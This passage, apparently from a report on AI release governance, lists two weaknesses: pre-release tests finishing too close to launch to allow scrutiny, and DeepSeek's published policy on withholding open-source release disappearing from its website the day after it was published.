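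- **Tests regularly finish just before the release date.** The committee then has little time to question a result, and the testers have little time to follow up anything odd.
- **Outsiders can no longer read the rules.** DeepSeek published its policy on the evening of 3 December 2026, and the document was gone from its website the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The removal doesn't show that DeepSeek abandoned the policy, but outsiders can't hold a developer to rules that it has taken down.
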